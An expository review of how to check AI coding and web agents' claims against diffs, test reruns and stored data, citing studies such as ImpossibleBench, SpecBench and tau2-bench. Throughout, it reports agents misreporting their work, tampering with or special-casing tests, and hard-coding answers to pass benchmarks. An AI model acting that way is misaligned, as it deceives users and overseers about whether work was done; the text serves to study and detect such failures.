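In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with known solutions. In 914 failures, the agent edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. In 97 of these, an earlier edit overlapped substantially with the known solution, but a later edit overwrote or spoiled the earlier one. Five of the earlier edits matched the solution exactly, and all five passed the full test suite when the researchers resubmitted them.

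One of the five concerned Django, a Python library for building websites. The agent correctly added a check for a missing maximum length. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same fix again and accidentally deleted a neighboring line. Its final patch contained only a script for reproducing the error. If the agent had reported "I added the check", the trajectory would have confirmed that it made the edit. But a reader would naturally take the sentence to mean that the check is in the code, which the final diff would have contradicted. Someone deciding whether to accept the work should test the claim against the final files.

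A harness can recover intermediate states by hashing the files before and after every step. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) does this for each Python file and records which ones changed, so it also catches edits made by shell commands. The researchers then rebuilt the starting state and replayed the actions. The raw output matched exactly in 236 of 240 replays, and the other four differed only in the text of failed package downloads.

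Jiang and colleagues also studied undone edits. They asked five models to keep refactoring 60 small Java programs (improving the code without changing what it does) for ten turns each. They counted parts of the code that the agent added and later removed, and parts that disappeared and came back, neither of which would appear in a final diff.

They also looked for turns in which the agent indicated that no edit was needed, or declined to make one, but edited the code anyway. Their keyword rules identified turns without edits with a precision of 0.720, which implies that about 28% of the turns they flagged did contain edits. Some of these were real contradictions and others were phrases the rules misread, but we can't tell from this figure how many were of each kind. The simulated user was also deliberately demanding. For any single turn, though, a diff shows immediately whether "I made no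 changes" is true.

### The right file, branch and revision

A diff can be accurate and still be evidence about the wrong thing. Two more of Yang and colleagues' cases show how this happens.

In the first case, a user wanted a card describing an AI model to show the reason for an error directly, instead of only in a tooltip. The agent edited a list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. The edit did roughly what the user had asked, but in a different part of the interface. The agent only later changed the separate code that draws the card. Because both places displayed similar information, a checker has to trace the card on the screen back to the code that draws it to catch this mistake.

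In the second, an agent fixed a project's release process, pushed the fix and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the fix was on the pull request's branch but not in the merged version. Comparing the times of the merge and the fix, or looking for the changed lines in the merged files, would have exposed the error.

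In a related case, an agent pushed its work to the wrong branch. The pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the project, but the agent pushed to a branch in the main project. It reported "Done", although the pull request had not changed.

A checker should make sure each diff covers the file, branch and revision that the claim is about. To check "The fix is in the release", the checker should compare the released version with the one before it, because a diff of the agent's working folder shows only that the fix exists in that folder.

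Wrong locations also account for much of the result in a small study from October 2026. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, rechecked announcements by a coordinating agent on AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents. Among 179 announcements they found ten distinct claims that a particular code fix was in place. They applied three criteria:

- **Modification time:** the named file changed at or after the time of the announcement. Seven claims passed.
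- **Location:** the protective code that the agent described was present in the named file. Six passed.
- **Sufficient detail:** the announcement gave a file path and a keyword, so that somebody else could look for the fix. Eight passed.

The main result is that four claims (40%) failed the location test, but none of them was a confirmed case of a missing fix. In two, the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a folder outside the search. In the fourth, the researchers later found the code within the folders they had searched, including in the named file, and could not reproduce their verdict. The time criterion is also odd, because an agent normally changes the file before it announces that a fix is finished.

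Ten claims from one agent are very weak evidence about agents in general. Treated as a sample, they are compatible with a failure rate from about 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei also operate the agent themselves, and they only checked the code and did not run it. Their results do support recording the file path and the exact search rule for each verdict, since without the rule nobody could explain the fourth failure.

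### How often descriptions and diffs disagree

Larger studies compare pull requests with the descriptions that agents wrote for them. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch in 406, or 1.7%. The score combines three rough signals: whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed, whether the agent changed the types of file it mentions, and whether the wording suits the type of task. The score missed about 45% of the mismatches that the researchers found when they judged 600 pull requests themselves. It is also much coarser than the claim-by-claim check that produced SWE-chat's 37.24%, so the two rates are compatible.

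They then classified the errors in 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes it had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes it had made. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 and had only 3.4% of those accepted.

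Other evidence is more favorable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their diffs slightly more closely than humans' did, with average similarity scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on one measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits well but were worse than humans at summarizing a whole pull request. But similarity scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because "added a timeout" and "removed a timeout" use nearly the same words. When Gong and colleagues used a similarity model to detect mismatches between descriptions and code, it flagged 60% of pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the validation sample were correct.

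Language models that read the diff do better, depending on the type of error. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered accurate commit descriptions in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file or giving a false purpose. Six open models caught 86% of the altered descriptions on average, but also flagged 36% of the accurate ones. With a plain prompt, the best model overall, gpt-oss-20B, detected 90% of wrong file paths but only 52% of false purposes. Newer models would probably do better on both. A program can check file paths without a model by comparing the names in the description with those in the diff, but the purpose of a change often can't be determined from the changed lines.

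## Claims about test results: running the tests again

A checker who doubts the claim "All 212 tests pass" can run the tests again, whereas sending an email or running a migration can seldom be repeated as a check. But readers interpret the claim in three different ways, and rerunning the tests verifies only one of them.

An agent's statement that the tests pass can mean that they passed when the agent ran them. To verify this, the checker finds the run in the tool-call log and confirms that no edit came after it. The statement can also mean that the tests pass on the code as delivered, which the checker can verify by running them again. Most readers also conclude that the invoice software works. Neither the log nor a rerun can show that, because the tests cover a limited number of situations and customers will produce others.

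The log and a rerun can also lead to different conclusions. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes 40 runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to write a function and a report. In five of them, the agent's first command created both the function and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed, and the agent corrected all five reports before it finished, so the premature claims don't appear in the final files.

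### How to rerun the tests

The checker starts from a fresh copy of the revision that the agent named, on a clean machine or in a new container (an isolated environment with its own files). In the agent's own working folder, the tests may pass only because of a file that the agent never committed or a database left over from an earlier step. Ghosh's harness stops the agent's container, then copies the files out and tests them in a new one, so no process that the agent started can interfere.

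The checker also needs the same versions of the outside libraries, which many projects list in a lock file. With a newer library, a rerun may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

The exact command matters because `pytest tests/test_export.py` runs the tests in one file, while `pytest` normally runs the whole suite. If the agent's command differs from the one the project uses for its full suite, the checker should run both.

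The exit status comes next. As with the migration, it may belong to a later command instead of the test program. Ghosh's scoring software at first recorded a pass when Sonnet ran failing tests and then displayed a file in the same command. The software scored four of the five premature reports incorrectly before Ghosh fixed it.

Even the right exit status isn't enough. Suppose the rerun of the invoice tests ends like this:

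```
collected 212 items
203 passed, 9 skipped
exit status: 0
```

The claim "All 212 tests pass" is false because nine tests were skipped, although none failed. The skipped tests need a database connection that the machine lacks, and pytest, a common test program for Python, doesn't count a skipped test as a failure. Those nine may well include the only tests that save an invoice and read its total back. The checker should record how many tests the program found, ran, skipped and failed. It should also compare the number found with the number at the starting revision, because three failing tests may have disappeared in between. Some test programs return 0, the code for success, even when they find no tests.

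If all 212 tests run and pass, the rerun supports the claim for that revision and environment. If some fail, the checker can reject the claim that they pass now, but the agent may still have seen them pass earlier. Some tests give different results on identical code, for instance because they depend on timing, so one rerun can mislead in either direction. Running the tests several times reduces this risk.

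### Checks that covered less than the claim

Two cases from the SWE-chat study by Yang and colleagues show real checks that succeeded without establishing what the agent said about them.

In one case, an agent ran Biome, a program that looks for errors and style problems in web code without running it, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files in 144 milliseconds and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." But that line gives only the number of files Biome read and fixed, and it appears whether or not Biome has found problems. A later run found a formatting error and printed the same kind of summary next to it. To catch this, a checker has to run Biome again without the filter and read the complete output, because the saved log contains only the line that the agent kept.

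The other case concerns a plugin for OpenCode, a coding agent, that hung at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and ran an initialization test, which passed in 19 milliseconds. It then told the user that the plugin "should start normally". But the test had used a mock client, a stand-in that returns prepared answers, instead of OpenCode's actual services, and the plugin hung again as soon as the user tried it. Rerunning the test would not have revealed the problem, since it would have passed again. The checker has to read the test to see which parts of the system it replaces. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said that the test used a mock and that startup in OpenCode was still unchecked.

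A test can also run the real program but miss a condition. In a third case, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). Two tests of this passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. But neither test used a table that already had a certain kind of key and was missing indexes. The code stopped early whenever a table had that key, so it never added the missing indexes.

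### How often passing code is wrong

Researchers have measured this problem mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. For each issue, an agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that come largely from the developers' pull request. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may not distinguish every correct patch from every incorrect one.

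Estimates of the share of passing patches that are incorrect have risen as the checks became stricter. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect and had passed because of a flaw in how the benchmark validated them. One such flaw, running only the test files changed in the pull request, is easy to avoid. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that it noticeably inflates the results and recommends running all the developers' tests by default, though some incorrect patches pass even then.

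*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5, to write tests that would catch wrong patches the existing tests had missed. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that was related to the known solution but that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote incorrect patches plausible enough to pass, and added tests to reject them. The stronger tests were run on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, from the 30 top agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. They rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.78%. The score of the leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

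In one issue, Django's code for connecting to a PostgreSQL database had to pass a password to another program, which accepts only text. The correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed when tested with a password stored as a number.

The figure of 19.78% depends on the new tests being fair, and some weren't at first. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that demanded details of the known solution, and repaired those tests before reporting the result. Excluding all rejections from those tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, about 15% of the total, which is the more cautious figure. Yu and colleagues also present 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that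 this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

Harder tasks do not solve the problem. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, the SWE-ABS method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while an automated review put that share at 4.1%. Tests for other tasks rejected working solutions by enforcing details nobody had asked for.

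How much a passing result proves depends heavily on where the tests come from. Organizers of programming contests write tests specifically to defeat wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches for contest problems that passed the tests but differed from the known solution, and judged only four (1.85%) to be wrong. An ordinary company's test suite, like that of the invoice software, probably resembles the SWE-bench tests more than the contest tests.

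A checker who suspects that a passing patch is wrong can look for an input on which it misbehaves. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for a set of training tasks and turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests. People can still disagree about whether a counterexample shows that a patch is wrong. When two of the researchers judged 15 of the supposedly wrong patches without knowing the verdicts, one considered 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) rates test suites by how well they separate correct from incorrect patches for the same issue.

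A project's maintainers also want more than correct behavior. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organization METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 pull requests written by AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that had actually been merged, and even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only badly written, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how often code that passes the tests doesn't work. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025 or earlier, and none had the chance to respond to feedback.

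The gap is much wider when an agent builds a whole program against tests it can see. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 such tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features, as a user would. For a database, the visible tests tried joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test used both in one query. The measure is

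gap = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organized its repeated attempts. In the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

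SpecBench calls this gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. The name fits some runs, such as one in which the agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table and returned stored answers. But an agent that tried honestly and failed to make two features work together would also produce a gap. The gap shows how far a passing visible suite overstates the quality of the program, but gives little evidence of the cause.

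### Changed, deleted and weakened tests

An agent that can edit the tests can make "All 212 tests pass" true without fixing anything. Suppose an invoice test requires a total of exactly 10.02 and the program returns 10.03. The agent could delete the test, mark it to be skipped, change the expected total to 10.03, or weaken the test to accept any total above zero. After either of the last two edits, the rerun still finds 212 tests, all passing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls such changes test-oracle tampering. Its definition also covers changes to the sample data that tests load and the stored outputs they compare against, so a checker who looks only at files with "test" in their names can miss some tampering.

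The usual response is to run the tests from the starting revision on the new code. This undoes every edit to the tests, but it can also reject good work. If an old test required the old rounding, the correct invoice fix will fail it. The checker should therefore run both the original and the delivered tests, and use the diff to decide whether the user's request called for each test change.

If an agent tampers with a test and then reverses the change, the final diff doesn't show it. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 changed a test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the file in the next call. Rerunning the restored test would show whether the code passes now, but only the log could show that the earlier pass came from an altered test and was therefore not evidence that the code worked.

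Rerunning the original tests cannot catch code written to fit them. For example, a function might be hard-coded to return 10.02 for the sample invoice in the test. To catch this, the checker needs tests that the agent has not seen, with different invoices.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

It is usually hard to prove that an agent cheated on a test, because a real solution could also pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by using tests that contradict the task, so any pass means that the agent violated the specification. The "one-off" version of each task changes one expected result, for example from 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that requires a different result for the same input. The benchmark includes both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench.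 The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was faulty.

The eight models they tested date from 2025. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, and the agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests, which was the main method of the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.
- They redefined what "equal" means. GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected values.
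- They kept a record of earlier calls, and returned one answer the first time and another the second.
- They wrote special cases for the exact inputs in the tests.

Ghosh repeated the LiveCodeBench part in November 2026 with three current Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All these passes were on one-off tasks and relied on special cases. None of the agents left an edited test behind.

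| Study | Model | Impossible tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, conflicting | 50% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 43% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 5.6% |
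| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 3.3% |

The two studies do not establish a trend over time because they used different harnesses. Ghosh's agents had tools and three submissions, while GPT-5's 2.9% comes from a setup with no tools and up to ten submissions. Ghosh also tested only one company's models on short, single-function problems, so the results do not show how current models behave on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where the 2025 models cheated most.

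These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers made honest success impossible. Some critics also question whether every pass is cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent facing inconsistent tests may repair them and say so. Some of the altered tests were also broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the changed test file did not compile, crashed when loaded or lacked a necessary file. An agent that edits such a file may only be trying to get it to run.

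CheatBench doesn't use contradictory tests, but its software tasks measure whether an agent searches the project's history for the existing fix. A copied fix would pass both the original and the hidden tests.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several defenses. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents solved fewer of the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only, and restoring the originals before scoring, kept normal performance up. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it could not stop agents from special-casing them. Giving agents a way to stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Opus 4.1. The wording of the instructions can matter as much as access to the tests. When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case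 tests, its passes on 60 one-off tasks fell from 22 to 1.

Ghosh collected 55 passes on impossible tasks in the pilot and first main experiment, and rerunning the visible tests would have confirmed all of them. Sonnet and Opus produced 52 of these passes and never mentioned the special case in the messages they wrote while working. But when Ghosh asked for a final report on what had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the agents disclosed it in all 55 cases. The wording of that request invites disclosure, and an agent writing to please its reader might disclose less.

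A language model also caught all 55, whether it read the records or only these final reports. Fixed rules that searched the logs and diffs for signs of tampering caught 27. The rules missed special cases that did not repeat the test's values literally, such as a line that returned zero whenever every input was zero.

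## Claims about web pages and applications: reading the resulting state

To verify the claim "The invoice page shows the new total", a checker has to open the page and read the total, preferably in a new browser session and with the same kind of account as the people who use it. A passing test suite isn't enough, because the live page may still run the old code or display a stored copy. The page can also display a number that the database doesn't contain, so the checker has to verify separately that the company's system holds the right total, which many readers will assume from the claim.

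### Four records of one action

A web application keeps its data in a database on a server. The browser sends requests to the server, builds a page from the responses and draws it on the screen. Each stage can leave a record that a checker can use.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What a person would have seen at that moment | Anything off screen or inside a closed panel |
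| Page structure (the browser's tree of texts, fields and buttons) | The exact text, including parts outside the visible area | Whether the server holds the same values |
| Network response | What the browser sent and how the server answered | What the page then displayed |
| Application database | The stored record | Whether users see it |

ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that one set of tests for web agents relies on network records because checks on the page structure break when a designer rearranges the page. But it acknowledges that network records can't confirm that particular text appears on the page, which is what the invoice claim is about.

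The four records can also contradict each other. Suppose an agent orders 12 boxes of paper through a company's order form. In one run, the page displays "Order saved" as soon as the agent presses the button, but the server rejects the order because the cost center is missing. In another run, the server saves the order, but the page displays a list that the browser stored five minutes earlier, which doesn't include the new order.

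| Record | Banner without an order | Order behind a stale page |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | "Order saved" | No new order in the list |
| Page structure | The text of the banner | The old list |
| Network response to the save request | An error | Success, with an order number |
| Database | No order | One order for 12 boxes |

If the agent reports "I placed the order" after both runs, a checker with only screenshots would accept the false claim and doubt the true one. The stale page can also lead an agent to order the paper again.

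### Saves that never reached the server

A successful network response doesn't prove that the server saved the data. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 519 tasks on seven websites, once on the normal site and once with an inserted fault. One type of fault returned a successful response to the browser but left the server's data unchanged. An agent could detect this by rereading the record. Six agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, failed 70% of 504 runs with this fault. They also failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites, so the fault doesn't explain every failure.

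Across all types of fault, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. The researchers had altered the websites to cause trouble, and an agent can declare a run finished without claiming success. People could handle many of the faults. In a smaller study with 140 of the tasks, the faults lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the agents on the full set.

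*LiveUIBench* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for medium priority on a task about wetland sensors. The interface confirmed the update and displayed "Normal", but the saved priority was low, even after a refresh.

The tool-call log can contain the same kind of unfounded confirmation. According to *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a helper function in Skyvern, a web-browsing agent, acts on the page and returns a result marked "completed" without rereading the page. That log entry is therefore evidence only that the helper ran.

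### Expected changes, forbidden changes and equivalent outcomes

With read access to the database, a checker can compare its contents before and after the run, much as Git compares files. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, do this for copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Their software saves every table at the start and at the end. It then lists the rows that the run added, deleted or modified, and compares the list with a specification. For the paper order, the specification might read:

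- **Expected:** one new order for 12 boxes of paper, with the right delivery address.
- **Ignored:** the order number and the time of creation, which differ from run to run.
- **Forbidden:** every other addition, deletion or modification.

A run passes only if the resulting state includes every expected change and no forbidden ones. Yin and colleagues use the same principle. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five plus an unrelated message.

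Many checks don't test for forbidden changes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its own checks would pass an agent that created the requested record and a duplicate. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models damaged records in 20 runs of one task, and the test platform scored 18 of those runs as successes. The platform checked the status of a change request, but the agents had altered its description, closing notes or other text. Comparing the whole database revealed the damage.

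*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the complete final database with a correct one in each of 507 business cases, which also catches duplicates and changes to unrelated records. The comparison software can itself have faults. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested its software by deliberately damaging each type of database and confirming that the software detected the damage.

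Like a diff of files, a database comparison misses changes that the agent later undid. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes checking both whether the final state is right and whether the user had authorized every step that changed data. The second check requires the log as well as the database.

A specification can also be too narrow. The checker has to decide in advance whether two orders of six boxes are as good as one order of 12. A specification can also be too narrow about how the agent reaches the result. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that one standard check requires a particular browser request. An agent that makes the same change through the site's API would fail, even though the resulting data are identical.

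### How often automatic checks reject correct work

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run, and people judged 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, because the agent had succeeded (10.7% of runs) or the task was broken (4.7%).

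| Benchmark | What its check reads | Failures reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | The agent's answer, the page address and the page | 23 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | The same, plus images | 23 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office software) | Records and fields in the application | 24 | 0% |
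| AssistantBench (open web) | The agent's answer, against a reference answer | 23 | 21.7% |

WorkArena's result is consistent with stored records being the most reliable thing to check, but with only 24 runs the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. OSWorld also reads the final state, but it rejected eight correct solutions that its checks did not cover. One of its tasks required a battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The AssistantBench errors all came from broken tasks, for instance when a search engine required visitors to prove they were human.

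Gan, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate with a newer model, GPT-5.5, in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They ran 165 web tasks under four settings and reviewed every failure. The reviewers relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots, the results of actions and the agent's answer. They used the agent's notes on its own progress only as a guide. They changed 47 of the 468 failure verdicts (10%) to successes. Common causes of the wrong verdicts were answers in an unexpected format and real changes that the check had missed.

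The same review supports ranking the agent's notes last. In the best-performing setting, 102 runs still counted as failures after the corrections, and in seven of those the agent had recorded 100% progress in its notes. In another failed run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report.

Neither study looked for failures that a benchmark had scored as successes, so the checks may also pass some failed runs. According to *WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow's 2025 revision of the WebArena benchmark, the original could pass an agent that opened the right page but never retrieved the data the user wanted. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and added checks of the stored data wherever a task changes something. It reduced wrongly rejected successes by about 11% for the agent its developers tested.

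### State checks and screenshot judges compared with people

Many evaluators instead give a language model the screenshots and ask it to judge whether the agent succeeded. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with state checks on 120 desktop tasks that people had also judged. The state checks agreed with the people on 113 tasks (94%), and the model judge agreed with them on 95 (79%).

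The judge typically erred on details that were small on the screen but important in the file, such as whether an agent had typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, or had formatted the wrong selection. The judge also did badly when the evidence had scrolled out of view in a terminal window.

A model wrote the state checks, and before repair their agreement with people was about 85%. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with a second model's. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the checks, and an automatic procedure fixed 68 of them.

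The comparison also favors state checks, because the researchers had removed 17 tasks whose results a program couldn't fully verify. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects two particular boxes. A screenshot is better evidence for that, and for a claim that the invoice total is readable.

On public websites, outsiders usually can't read the database, so judges work from screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three such judges with human verdicts on two sets of runs. WebVoyager gives the model all the screenshots together, and WebJudge selects a few relevant ones. The paper's own judge, the Universal Verifier, first writes a list of requirements without seeing the run, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each requirement.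 It also looks for side effects such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

In the table, "accepted failures" is the share of failed runs that the judge marked as successful, and "rejected successes" is the share of successful runs that it marked as failed.

| Judge | Model | Accepted failures, in-house set | Rejected successes, in-house set | Accepted failures, outside set | Rejected successes, outside set |
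|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues' judge accepted 8% of failures in the outside set, although they emphasize that it almost never accepts a failure. The outside set is the fairer test because they developed the judge against the in-house set. The judge also rejected nearly a third of the successes in both sets. With the newer model, the two older judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. None of the three judges reads the database, so all of them could accept a failure that shows the "Order saved" banner.

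A judge's accuracy may not carry over from one agent to another. WebJudge agreed with people in 85.7% of cases in an earlier evaluation, but in only 64% on the outside set. Rosset and colleagues also cite AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 expert-labeled runs. No model judge in that study exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

People also disagree about whether a run succeeded. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful and rejected eight. In the outside set, their judge agreed with people (kappa 0.58) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). So some of the "errors" in these studies come from disagreement about how strictly to read a request.

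### False success in customer service and personal apps

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the largest study of cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the stored data contradict the claim. It uses two benchmarks that score a run by examining the resulting data rather than the agent's words.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. Advani collected 9,876 public runs by eight models and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Messages with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as false successes, and those with phrases such as "I cannot" counted as honest failures. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

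| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for retail.) These percentages are shares of failed runs. Of all 9,876 runs, 616, or about 6%, ended in a false success. Among failed runs, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

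The labeling rules don't check whether the action claimed in the message took place. Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel one flight and rebook another, and the agent cancels the flight, forgets the rebooking and writes "Your flight has been cancelled". The run fails, and the rules would label it a false success although the sentence is true. This probably makes the rate somewhat too high as a measure of false sentences.

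In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and write either "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. In the 1,879 failed runs counted for the other two, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). This share is high largely because the count excludes runs that stopped without writing a status. The two designs had 1,042 of those, and including them as failures would lower the share to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures.

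### Why the telecom rate was only 3%

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works. Advani hypothesizes that this second observer may discourage false claims.

The data can't confirm it. Telecom is the only domain of this kind and contains just 15 false successes. Its tasks also involve repairing a device, while those in the other domains involve changing an order or a booking. Some of the labeling phrases, such as "refund" and "reservation", suit shops and airlines better than phone repairs, so the rules may have missed false claims in telecom. A proper test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

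### Can a judge detect false success from the transcript?

Advani also tested whether language models could detect false success by reading the record of a run. The measure is AUROC. A detector gives each run a suspicion score, and

AUROC = the probability that a random false success scores higher than a random genuine success.

Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on tau2-bench. The best combination scored 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Giving the judge the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple classifier that weighs words and pairs of words, trained on labeled runs, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on.

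On AppWorld, the reported AUROC is 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the classifier, but these figures are less useful because Advani compared false successes with honest failures rather than genuine successes. The judges were asked whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was "no" in both groups, so a perfect judge would give every run the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. A checker can separate the two groups without a classifier by reading the status the agent wrote.

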